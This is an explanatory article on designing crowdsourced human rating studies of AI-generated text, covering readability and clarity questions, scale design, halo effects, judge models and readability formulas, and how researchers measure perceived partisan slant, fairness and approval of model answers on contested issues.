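# Crowdsourced Human Ratings of AI-Generated Text for Readability and Balance

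## What a rating study measures and how it is put together

A crowdsourced rating study measures the quality of machine-written text by paying ordinary people to read and score it. These raters usually come from a crowdsourcing platform, an online service such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk that supplies participants. Each rater reads a few texts and answers the same questions about each on a fixed scale. The researchers then combine the answers into a score for each system that produced the texts, where a system is a language model or a model with a given prompt. Developers use the scores to choose between systems or to check whether a new version improves on the old one.

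Researchers use human ratings to measure qualities such as readability, which is how easy readers find a text to read and follow, and balance, which is how fairly a text treats the opposing positions on a contested question. People have rated machine-written text for something like readability since the 1960s. Interest in balance is more recent and partly political. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that AI companies now tune their models against their own neutrality tests. According to the paper, none of these tests uses human ratings.

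### Why people still do the rating

Software can score text far more cheaply than people can. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a human-written reference. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, concludes that these measures track human judgment poorly, especially on open-ended tasks. Contested political questions also have no single reference answer to compare a text against.

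The newer alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the criteria and returns a score. Becker and colleagues report that judge models often agree with human preferences but also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position on the page, and sometimes text in their own style. That list comes from a 2023 study, and models have improved a great deal since, so the current size of each bias is uncertain. A more durable reason for keeping people involved is that developers test judge models against human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes human preference as a reference for validating automated evaluators.

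How far a judge model can replace people depends on the quality being rated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that substitution may be fine where the stakes are low and the quality is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard wherever normative judgment is involved, as in safety assessment and mental health. Balance looks like another such case, but it is hard to say who the experts are. The opponents of a policy are an obvious group to ask whether an answer has treated them fairly.

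Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, pointed out that if an objective measure of a good translation existed, engineers could presumably build it into the translation program, and the measure would then be useless as an independent check. The same problem arises when developers train a system to score well with a judge model and then report that judge's scores.

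Crowd ratings are not a gold standard. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, complain that researchers treat human evaluation as a panacea. They cite work on machine translation in which crowd workers agreed so little with professional linguists that automatic measures sometimes matched the linguists' judgments better. The case for crowd raters is strongest when researchers want to know how readers themselves react. The evidence is fairly good for readability. Becker and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which experts and non-experts gave strongly correlated ratings of readability and clarity. Using crowd raters to judge balance is riskier. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a finding that Mechanical Turk workers rely more on a text's form than on its content. If that holds for balance, workers may rate a smoothly written answer as fairer than it is.

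### Readability, comprehension and balance

Suppose someone asks a system whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre at busy hours, and the system produces this (invented) answer:

> Yes. A charge gets traffic moving again and pays for better buses. Some drivers grumble about the cost at first, but they soon get used to it.

Almost any adult will find that answer easy to read, so it should score well on readability, which readers judge for themselves. It should also do well on comprehension, which researchers measure with questions that have right answers. Anyone asked where the money goes, for example, will say buses. The answer does poorly on balance because it presents opponents as grumblers and leaves out their argument that the fee falls hardest on people who must drive to work and can least afford it. An answer that set out both cases in dense legal prose would do well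 on balance but poorly on readability and comprehension.

Balance also differs from perceived slant, the political side that raters think a text favours. Stray and colleagues observe that a refusal to answer has no slant but may still satisfy nobody. They therefore define neutrality as high and equal approval from both sides of the issue.

These names need care, because researchers use them loosely. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers that all reported "fluency". One said only that its raters judged fluency, another meant grammatical correctness, and the third meant grammar plus logic. Their own taxonomy keeps four neighbouring qualities apart:

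- Readability is reading ease in the sense of the classic formulas, which reward short words and short sentences.
- Fluency is how well the text flows. Very short, repetitive sentences can score high on readability and low on this.
- Understandability is whether readers can understand the text at all, and researchers commonly check it with comprehension questions.
- Clarity is whether readers can understand it easily.

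Readability as raters judge it for themselves overlaps with the first and last of these. Readers need to see the question the raters saw to know what a study measured, but it is often unavailable. Gehrmann and colleagues report on a survey of 165 papers containing 478 evaluation questions. For 279 of the questions, the papers did not define the quality being rated, and for 311 they did not report the exact wording.

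### Reliability, validity and two kinds of disagreement

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if other raters, or the same raters again, did the rating. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after. A score can be reliable without being valid. If supporters of the congestion charge all gave the answer above top marks for fairness simply because they liked its conclusion, a new group of supporters would do the same. The score would be reliable, but it would not be a valid score for fairness because it would measure agreement with the conclusion.

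Disagreement between raters means different things for readability and balance. Similar readers should more or less agree on whether a text is easy. If five of them find the congestion answer easy and a sixth calls it very hard, the sixth most likely skimmed it or misread the scale. Readers with different backgrounds may have real grounds to disagree. An accountant may easily read a page on tax law that other people find hard, and Gehrmann and colleagues note that even judgments of grammar can depend on a rater's dialect. Among similar readers, however, most of the disagreement is noise, and adding raters will average it out.

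The two sides, meaning the groups of raters who hold opposing positions on the question a text discusses, may rate its balance differently for good reason. An opponent of the charge may mark the answer down for an omission that a supporter had little reason to notice. Adding raters will not remove that gap, and a single average over both sides hides it, so balance needs to be scored separately for each side. Gehrmann and colleagues warn against discarding raters for disagreeing with the rest unless the researchers know that subjectivity is not the cause. A cleaning rule that works well for readability ratings could remove a real difference between the sides from balance ratings.

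Ratings do not always differ between sides. Stray and colleagues had a model write answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on tradeoffs. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, even though the sides disagreed strongly about the issues. A large gap is therefore informative about the text, since partisanship alone does not guarantee one. However, raters' responses to the statements about approval, bias and fairness were strongly correlated, so it is unclear whether raters judge fairness separately from whether they like an answer.

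### How rating scales became standard

The practice grew out of machine translation. *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (Pfafflin, 1965) describes a study done at Bell Telephone Laboratories with engineers as readers. Other researchers had earlier asked people to rate the overall quality of translated passages, and the scores varied widely. Pfafflin gave readers the simpler task of sorting single sentences into clear, unclear and meaningless. Engineers also took multiple-choice comprehension tests on passages from the same material.

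Readers' opinions of the human and machine translations differed far more than their comprehension scores. Readers averaged 32.7 correct answers out of 41 on human translations and 28.4 on machine translations. In a second test, where they could look back at the text, the averages were 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Yet 87% of the readers who gave an opinion on the human translations called them adequate in themselves, against 10% for the machine translations. Pfafflin attributed this partly to irritation at bad grammar and partly to the extra effort of reading, and the machine versions did take longer to read. A readability rating can pick up that extra effort, which a comprehension score can miss.

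Carroll disliked comprehension tests for this purpose because every text needs its own test and some tests are harder than others. Instead, he sorted about two hundred translated sentences into nine piles that seemed equally far apart, then wrote a description of each pile, from "Hopelessly unintelligible" to "Perfectly clear and intelligible". This gave him a nine-point scale for intelligibility, and he built a second one for fidelity to the original. He kept the two separate because a translation can be perfectly intelligible and still contradict its source, just as the congestion answer is easy to read but unfair. In his data, though, the two scores were closely correlated. His raters were much more selected than a crowd, with eighteen Harvard students who had high verbal test scores and a science background, and eighteen skilled readers of Russian.

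From 1991 the US defence research agency ARPA ran repeated evaluations of the translation systems it funded. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the method changed as the organisers learned which properties were worth measuring. The method came to include five-point scales for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's meaning survives. Crowdsourcing then made raters cheap. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the claim that a few Mechanical Turk workers could replace one expert dates to 2008. Later studies qualified that claim heavily.

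By 2021, human evaluations usually used a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Human evaluation of automatically generated text*, by van der Lee and colleagues, found little agreement on how to run these evaluations, but Gehrmann and colleagues report that 82 of the 147 studies it counted used Likert scales. Becker and colleagues found 22 papers that used Likert scales and ten that used pairwise comparison, in which raters pick the better of two texts.

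Critics cited by Gehrmann and colleagues argue that rating scales are unintuitive and give low agreement between raters, while other researchers found that scales and comparisons rank systems in much the same order. Scales have one practical advantage for measuring balance, because a comparison only shows which of two answers raters think is fairer, and both may be unfair.

### The parts of a study

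*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. Much of the form concerns six choices that a careful team makes before the first rater starts.

Researchers first choose the texts at random, at random within categories, or by hand, and the method affects the scores. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to highly charged, and approval was lower for answers to the charged ones.

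Researchers then decide who the raters will be, how to find them and what practice to give them. A study of balance also has to establish each rater's position on the issues. Stray and colleagues asked one survey question per issue, and labelled the sides "for" and "against" to avoid treating every issue as liberal versus conservative.

A rating question is a statement or question that a rater answers about a text on a fixed scale. For example, Stray and colleagues used the statement "This AI response is fair", with five answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

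The assignment plan sets which rater reads which texts, and in what order. Both can affect the ratings. In Pfafflin's study, readers who saw only machine-translated sentences judged 49% of them clear, while readers who saw the same sentences mixed with human translations judged 39% of the machine translations clear. Researchers guard against such effects by counterbalancing, which means varying the texts and their order across raters so that neither favors any one system.

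Researchers use exclusion rules to decide which ratings to discard. Many of these rules rely on attention checks, which are questions or planted texts that test whether a rater is reading carefully. Shimorina and Belz distinguish between excluding a rater entirely and excluding only some of that rater's answers. Researchers who write the rules after seeing the data can, even unintentionally, exclude the raters whose answers went against the result they hoped for.

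The last part is aggregation, the rule that turns many individual ratings into one score for a text or a system. Stray and colleagues converted the five answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and calculated approval separately for each side.

Belz and colleagues separate the quality that a study measures from the design of the experiment. The quality stays the same whether the study has eight users or two hundred. That separation works for readability, at least among similar readers. For balance, the choice of raters affects which quality is measured. A panel made up only of supporters of one side would measure whether those supporters find a text fair, which is a different quality from balance.

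### A small study as an example

In an example study, three systems, A, B and C, each answer the same 24 contested questions, including the one on the congestion charge, which gives 72 texts. Raters answer at least two rating questions about each text, one on readability and one on balance. Every text gets six ratings on each rating question, three from each side. Seventy-two raters each read six texts, so each rating question collects 432 ratings.

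| Part of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Systems | 3 |
| Contested questions | 24 |
| Texts (3 × 24) | 72 |
| Ratings per text, on each rating question | 6 (3 from each side) |
| Raters | 72 |
| Texts per rater | 6 |
| Ratings per rating question (72 × 6) | 432 |

The number of raters equals the number of texts only because each rater reads six texts and each text needs six raters. The study is modest but ordinary in size. The median evaluation of generated text covers 100 texts, according to figures from Gehrmann and colleagues, and 39% of studies use five raters or fewer. Stray and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,600 texts and 7,434 raters.

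A rater's side can differ from text to text. Someone who supports the congestion charge and opposes rent control counts as "for" on one text and "against" on the other. The researchers therefore have to learn each rater's position on each question and use it to fill the three places on each side of every text, rather than recruit two fixed groups of 36.

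## Writing the questions on readability and clarity

### Whose reading, and which quality

The example study needs a rating question on readability, but "Is this answer readable?" is too vague. One rater may take it to be about grammar, and another may take it to be about whether a child could follow the text. Their scores will differ even if both found the answer equally easy to read.

*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that how easy a text is to read depends partly on what the reader already knows. Raters also consider prior knowledge. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) analysed the reasons raters gave for placing 90 short explanations at elementary, high-school or graduate level. Raters cited wording most often, but they also often justified a high-school or graduate rating by the stage of education at which people learn the topic.

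Researchers can describe the intended reader and ask raters to judge on that person's behalf, or they can recruit intended readers and ask about their own experience. Recruiting intended readers is better when possible, because other raters have to guess what those readers would find easy to read. The systems in the example study write for the general public, so the raters are the intended readers and can report how easy they found each answer. Researchers studying texts for ten-year-olds cannot recruit children on Prolific, so they have to ask adults to judge on the children's behalf.

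The question should also cover only one quality. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a "fluency" scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means the text flows naturally and is easy to follow, and a 0 means it is choppy, awkward or hard to understand. The scale doesn't describe the scores in between. The congestion answer is a little choppy but very easy to understand, so a careful rater could defend almost any score. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) has a similar problem, since its instructions to human raters define quality as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seems. The instructions do usefully tell raters to treat simple English as no worse than complex English.

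A short list of things to ignore can help raters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives its judge model such a list for fluency, which includes false claims, formality and length. The list has to suit the quality being rated. The fluency list also includes a note that dense, jargon-heavy prose can be fully fluent, which is reasonable for fluency but wrong for readability, because jargon is much of what makes a text hard for the general public.

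Questions can also split qualities too finely. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, had 20 people judge eight texts on qualities including comprehensibility, understandability, readability and fluency. Each quality had its own definition, but participants still found that they overlapped and called them circular. Ordinary raters probably cannot score readability and clarity separately, even though the two may be distinct in a taxonomy. The example study asks about them together as "easy to read and follow".

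### Labels, points and sliders

Survey researchers have studied answer scales for decades, but mostly with questions about attitudes and health, so their results apply to text ratings only by analogy.

The evidence fairly consistently favours labelling every point on a rating scale. Menold and Kemper (2015), in *The Impact of Frequency Rating Scale Formats*, note that putting words on every answer seems to reduce differences in how people interpret the scale. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* describes web experiments in which the colour of a scale's shading changed people's answers until the researchers labelled every point. It also reports that symmetrical labels tend to give more reliable answers. "Very hard, hard, neither, easy, very easy" is symmetrical, whereas "poor, fair, good, very good, excellent" has mostly positive labels.

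The numbers on a rating scale can also affect answers. According to a review of earlier studies in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end. It is safest to show raters only the verbal labels, without numbers.

In a second Fraunhofer study, *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned a page for rating AI text and labelled every point on its five-point scale. Five people used the old page, and five others used the new one. Middle answers fell from 59 to 33 of the 400 ratings in each group, or from about 15% to 8%. However, the redesign also changed the layout, the instructions and the way raters looked up definitions, so the labels may not have caused the drop.

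The choice between five and seven points matters less. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* cites one study that found five-point and seven-point scales equally reliable and nine-point scales best, and another that found five points best and ten or more worse. In *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, one analysis found four to six answers optimal, because with more than six the analysts usually had to merge neighbouring ones. A classic review summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* found two or three answers too few and no benefit beyond nine. It explains that extra points let people express finer differences, but people who cannot tell the points apart choose between them more or less at random. Five points are preferable here because they are easier to label than seven.

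In the web experiments that *Slider versus Likert scales* reviews, people took longer with sliders and skipped more questions. The few comparisons of measurement quality found little difference, although a slider seems to offer more precision. *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales* explains that the handle's starting position can bias answers towards it, and that a handle left in place could mean either a real answer or no answer. More people also abandoned surveys with sliders, especially people with less formal education. Losing them would harm a readability study, since they may be the readers who find the texts hardest.

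Visual analogue scales, on which people click a point on a line, do better than sliders, on which they drag a handle. In *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research*, Funke and Reips randomly assigned people to five-point scales or to lines with 250 positions. People given the lines adjusted their answers more often but did not drop out more or take longer. An older experiment described in *Using Visual Analogue Scales in eHealth* found dropout of 8.2% with lines and 4.4% with ordinary buttons, but its lines ran on slow-loading Java software that may have caused the difference. A clickable line is a reasonable alternative to five labelled buttons. Researchers should not switch between the two partway through a series of studies, because the same text can get different ratings on each.

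Raters can also compare texts instead of scoring them. Popp and colleagues tried four methods, with five people per method: scoring from 1 to 5, answering yes or no, choosing between two texts, and picking the best and worst of four. Scoring took 26 minutes on average, and choosing between two texts took 61. GPT-4 came first for comprehensibility with every method. Luminous, a German model, came second with three methods but last when raters picked the best and worst. The study had only two texts per model, one chosen as good and one as bad, and Luminous's bad text was a colon followed by the letters A to E. The result is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general, and the models are long out of date.

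### One question or several

Researchers often ask two or more questions about a quality and average the answers. If two questions measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between them. For example, if the questions correlate at 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75.

The gain depends on both questions measuring the same thing. When Popp and colleagues had raters score answers from 1 to 5, a wordy GPT-4 answer and a short Luminous answer tied for first on the single question about comprehensibility, with 4.8. The researchers also averaged that question with the ones on readability, fluency, understandability and lack of repetition. On that average, the Luminous answer scored about 4.7 and the GPT-4 answer 4.3, mostly because raters had given the GPT-4 answer only 3.0 for lack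 of repetition. Neither result is wrong, but the average measures concision as well as comprehensibility.

The example study asks only one question about reading ease, because raters can probably report it well enough with one. Each extra question would also add 432 answers.

### Example texts

Even with good labels, raters may disagree about how hard "very hard" is. Example texts with their scores give everyone the same reference points. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had people score explanations for clarity and informativeness on seven-point scales. Mechanical Turk workers barely agreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.139, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers then hired graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and kept only those who passed a test. Alpha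 rose to 0.721. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the examples, because the second group was also more educated, had passed a test and was paid by the hour.

An example can also pull scores towards itself. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, with 40 workers for each scale format. Agreement on coherence was 0.77 on a six-point scale with no example, where 1 means identical scores. It rose to 0.92 when workers saw a human-written reply with a value of 100 and scored the others relative to it. Santhanam and Shaikh credit the continuous scale, but the example may have contributed as much to the rise. The example may also have done harm, because the correlation between readability and coherence ratings was 0.1 on the six-point scale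 and 0.79 with the example. Workers may have judged each reply as better or worse than the example and used that one verdict for both questions.

### The halo effect

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when one impression of a thing influences people's judgments of its other qualities. For example, a rater might call a text fair because it is smoothly written.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested for halos by asking Prolific workers to mark specific errors in language models' answers, including some that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but should be no less accurate than usual, and the instructions were to judge accuracy regardless of the prompt. Workers still marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as for irrelevance, but not for repetition or bad formatting,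 which are easy to see. This suggests that halos are strongest where checking takes effort, as it does for balance, because a rater has to notice missing arguments.

Confident style had a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues had models answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors workers marked with those they had carefully marked themselves. Workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Across all the answers, ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and at 0.53 with ratings of complexity, though better answers may simply have been more assertive. The models are now outdated, but the finding is about the raters, and there is no obvious reason why people would have become less impressed by confidence since. An answer that opens with a flat "Yes", as the congestion answer does, may get higher ratings for sounding confident.

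To look for a halo, researchers can start with the correlation between two questions across all texts. A high figure is suspicious but not conclusive, because a bad system may write texts that are both hard to read and unfair. Comparing raters of the *same* text removes that explanation. Suppose six raters score the congestion answer like this, with 5 as the best score (the numbers are invented):

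| Rater | Position on the charge | Readability | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | For | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | For | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Against | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Against | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Against | 3 | 1 |

The two columns correlate at 0.85, although everyone read the same text. Six ratings of one text are weak evidence, so the researchers would repeat this for all 72 texts and pool the results. They would first subtract each rater's average, since some people give high scores to everything.

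The table also shows that supporters of the charge give the answer an average of 4.7 for readability, while opponents give it 3.3. The answer's short words are no harder for opponents to read. If readers consistently rate texts as easier to read when they agree with them, the readability question partly measures agreement.

The surest remedy is to have different people answer the two questions, as Hosking and colleagues did for overall quality and specific errors. The example study would then need 144 raters instead of 72. A cheaper option is to tell raters what to ignore and then check the correlations.

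### Formulas, judge models and readers

Readability formulas avoid halos altogether, because they only count things. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the most widely used, estimates the US school grade that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The congestion answer has 27 words, 3 sentences and 35 syllables, so its grade is 3.5 + 15.3 − 15.6, or about 3.2. At that grade, an eight-year-old should be able to read it.

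The formula is a poor guide to what readers think of AI-written explanations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached 0.37. Readers rated one summary 4.05 out of 5, while most formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary used the long, rare term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease. The formulas counted the long words but could not account for the explanation.

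Five language models acting as judges did better, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. The best prompt specified an adult reader and described both ends of the scale. With only 60 texts, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, so the models' lead over Flesch-Kincaid is more certain than their lead over the best formula.

Belem and colleagues ran a larger comparison on five datasets, using a rank correlation that tends to give lower figures. Their judge model, Llama 3.3, reached 0.73 on one dataset. That figure probably overstates how well it could replace raters. In some of the datasets, the "human judgment" is the intended level, set by a writer or a school curriculum, and no reader rated the text. On the dataset with the most reader judgments, about 111,000 comparisons between excerpts, the best judge reached 0.59 and a count of difficult words reached 0.40. On explanations written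 by GPT-4, the best judge reached 0.53 and a count of syllables reached 0.47. The syllable count did that well partly because the longer explanations were also harder. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

Formulas and judge models can also give opposite results. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) scored every abstract published from 1987 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The formulas showed readability declining throughout. Six judge models showed it staying roughly flat, then rising sharply after 2022, when researchers began to write with AI. Either the abstracts became easier to follow, or the judge models gave higher scores to the polish that AI assistants add. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right, and the paper recommends combining formulas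 with calibrated human judgments instead of relying on a single judge model.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-technology papers published before ChatGPT. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs, each containing an original passage and its GPT-3.5 version, without being told which was which. Two researchers judged each pair, choosing which text better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently" on a four-point scale from "strongly A" to "strongly B".

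Readers found the rewrites clearer. The average preference was 0.44 on a scale with a maximum of 2, a small to moderate effect of 0.38 standard deviations. The rewrites also tended to use longer and more complex words, which a readability formula would score as harder to read. The effect for typical rewrites is probably smaller, because Miletić and Falk chose from the pairs whose versions differed most. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

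The study offers some evidence against a strong halo effect. If a smooth style strongly influenced every rating, the rewrites should have gained about as much on every quality. Instead the effect was 0.26 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity, and 0.10 for trustworthiness, the last of which was not statistically significant. This evidence is limited because the readers were experts and the trustworthiness questions were not well written. One was "The authors appeared competent and trustworthy", which combines two qualities. The other was "I remained critical of the authors' arguments while reading", which a reader could agree with out of distrust or simply from reading carefully.

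### Two rubrics for the example study

A rubric is a rating question together with its scale and instructions. Here are a bad one and a good one for the example study.

| | Bad rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Not stated | "Answer for yourself. You do not need to know about the topic." |
| Question | "How clear and well written is this answer?" | "How easy or hard was this answer to read and follow?" |
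| Scale | 1 to 10, where 10 is excellent | Very hard, hard, neither easy nor hard, easy, very easy |
| What to ignore | Not stated | "Ignore whether the answer is right, whether it is fair, and whether you agree with it." |
| Examples | None | Three short answers about school uniforms, with their scores |

The bad rubric would measure general approval. A supporter of the congestion charge might give the answer a 9 for being brisk and right, and a teacher might give it a 4 for lacking detail. If system B scored half a point higher than system A, its developers could not tell whether B's answers were written more simply, contained more information or supported more popular positions.

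The good rubric would measure how easy raters found the text to read, not how well they understood it. Raters on both sides should rate the congestion answer "easy" or "very easy". Two of the rubric's three examples should be equally simple, one fair and the other one-sided, and both marked "very easy". The third should be fair but dense, and marked "very hard", so that raters can see that fairness does not affect the score. The examples are about school uniforms, so the study's 24 questions should not include that topic, or raters may just copy the example scores.

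The last step is to pilot the rubric, because researchers are bad at predicting what raters will miss. In the first study by Mertsiotaki and colleagues, the definitions appeared when participants hovered over a small icon. Many never found them, and clicking the icon sent participants back to the top of the page. Even after the redesign, two of the five participants had trouble finding the definitions. For the example study, a pilot with about five people from outside the research team would be enough. A researcher would sit with them while they rate a few answers and explain each score aloud. If someone marks the congestion answer down for ignoring poorer drivers, the instructions need revising.

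## Writing the questions on balance and even-handedness

The instructions for the readability question tell raters to ignore whether they agree with an answer. The balance question can include the same instruction, but raters will find it harder to follow, because opponents of the congestion charge are more likely than supporters to notice what the answer about it leaves out.

Researchers have asked about four different things. In the table below, the wordings on fairness and approval come from Stray and colleagues, and the other two are illustrations.

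| Subject of the question | Wording | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant | "Does this answer favour Democrats, Republicans or neither?" | Unfairness on issues that do not divide people by party |
| Fairness or bias | "This AI response is fair" or "This AI response is biased against my view" | One-sidedness that suits the rater |
| Approval | "I approve of this AI response" | The reason for the approval, which may be clear writing or a shared opinion |
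| Equal help | "Is the essay for the charge as good as the essay against it?" | Whether the system answers an ordinary question fairly |

### Which party an answer favours

Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest study of perceived partisan slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the anonymised answers head to head. They made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 per person. Raters said whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025). The researchers averaged these judgments to score each model.

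Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. One answer that raters placed on the left, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was an argument for abolishing the death penalty because executed people get no second chance. It included nothing about victims' families or deterrence.

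The ranking of companies quickly went out of date. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-strongest left slant in the first round, and Hall reports that xAI's Grok had the strongest in a new round in late summer 2025. In 2026, Stray and colleagues found that Grok was the only one of five models whose ordinary answers did not lean liberal.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. Raters, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison notes that the neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Some also included more arguments. One, from a Google model, gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra arguments and how much from the vocabulary. If crowd workers rely more on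 form than on content, a developer could improve a slant score just by adding "this is a complex issue" to every answer.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters judged unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that people do not want AI to echo their politics. But the result could partly be a halo effect, since people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted.

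The main weakness of asking about slant is that not every issue divides people by party. Stray and colleagues asked each participant for a position on four issues, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. A rater who doesn't know which party favours congestion charges will probably choose "neither", even though the congestion answer is plainly one-sided.

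Whichever question they ask, researchers should hide the model's name from raters. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. The experiment measured persuasion, not ratings, but people who distrust a model's arguments because of its reputation would probably also rate it as less fair.

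Researchers should also collect the answers for a rating study from accounts with no history, or the scores will partly reflect the politics of whoever typed the questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. Two AI judges scored the answers from −3, favouring Democrats, to +3, favouring Republicans. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote recommended a candidate outright.

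### Fairness, bias and approval

Stray and colleagues avoided the party question. For their dataset, PARETO, participants rated each answer on the fairness, bias and approval statements in the table and on two more, that it "includes my view" and that the AI "did a good job of summarizing this issue". They then rated one statement about trusting the AI and one about using it again. The statements within each group appeared in random order.

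A statement about "my view" is only useful if the researchers know what that view is, so Stray and colleagues asked for the participant's position before showing each answer. They used a question as close as possible to one that pollsters already ask. For gun control, they searched an archive of past polls and found three candidates. They chose the one about whether it is more important to protect gun owners' rights or to control gun ownership, because it captured the disagreement best and pollsters had used it in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. They then adapted the wording.

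A standard question lets researchers compare their raters with the public, and it makes it harder to define the sides in a way that makes a system look good. The drawback is that participants had to pick one of two positions, so people with no firm opinion were still counted on a side. Asking for a position just before showing the text may also put people in a partisan frame of mind. The researchers in the example study can avoid this by asking in a separate survey some days earlier, since they need to know the raters' positions before they assign texts.

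Stray and colleagues report moderate to strong positive correlations among responses to all seven statements. They cite older research in which people's ratings of news for accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty also correlated. They conclude that their statements all measure one thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval.

The statement that correlated least with the others was "This AI response is biased against my view". It is the only one where agreement counts against the response, so the researchers reversed its scale. Stray and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the extra mental effort that reversed statements require. Carelessness would have a similar effect. On their scale from 0 to 1, someone who selects "agree" for every statement gives a response 0.75 for fairness and approval but 0.25 on the reversed statement, so the statement also served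 as an attention check.

The content of the reversed statement may better explain the difference. A fair-minded supporter of the congestion charge could say that the congestion answer is unfair and also, correctly, that it is not biased against supporters. Because the only reversed statement differs from the others in both content and direction, nobody can separate the two effects.

Other results from the same study suggest that people distinguish between finding an answer fair and approving of it. On average, participants' approval was just under 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued only for their own side, but their agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower. It is encouraging that people will call an answer fair even when it gives space to their opponents, but they also thought a one-sided answer in their favor was about as fair. Supporters of the congestion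 charge may therefore be almost unable to detect that the congestion answer is one-sided, and a fairness question will only work if opponents answer it too.

Approval has a different problem, which is that people approve of answers for many reasons. Stray and colleagues asked participants to explain what they liked or disliked, and had a language model sort the comments. When participants liked a model's ordinary answer, 82% of their comments praised its clarity and concision and only 29% its balance. When they liked an answer written to be balanced, the figures were 72% and 66%. This may not matter to a developer who wants to know whether people will accept an answer. But a study that measures readability separately would count much of it twice if it also asked about approval.

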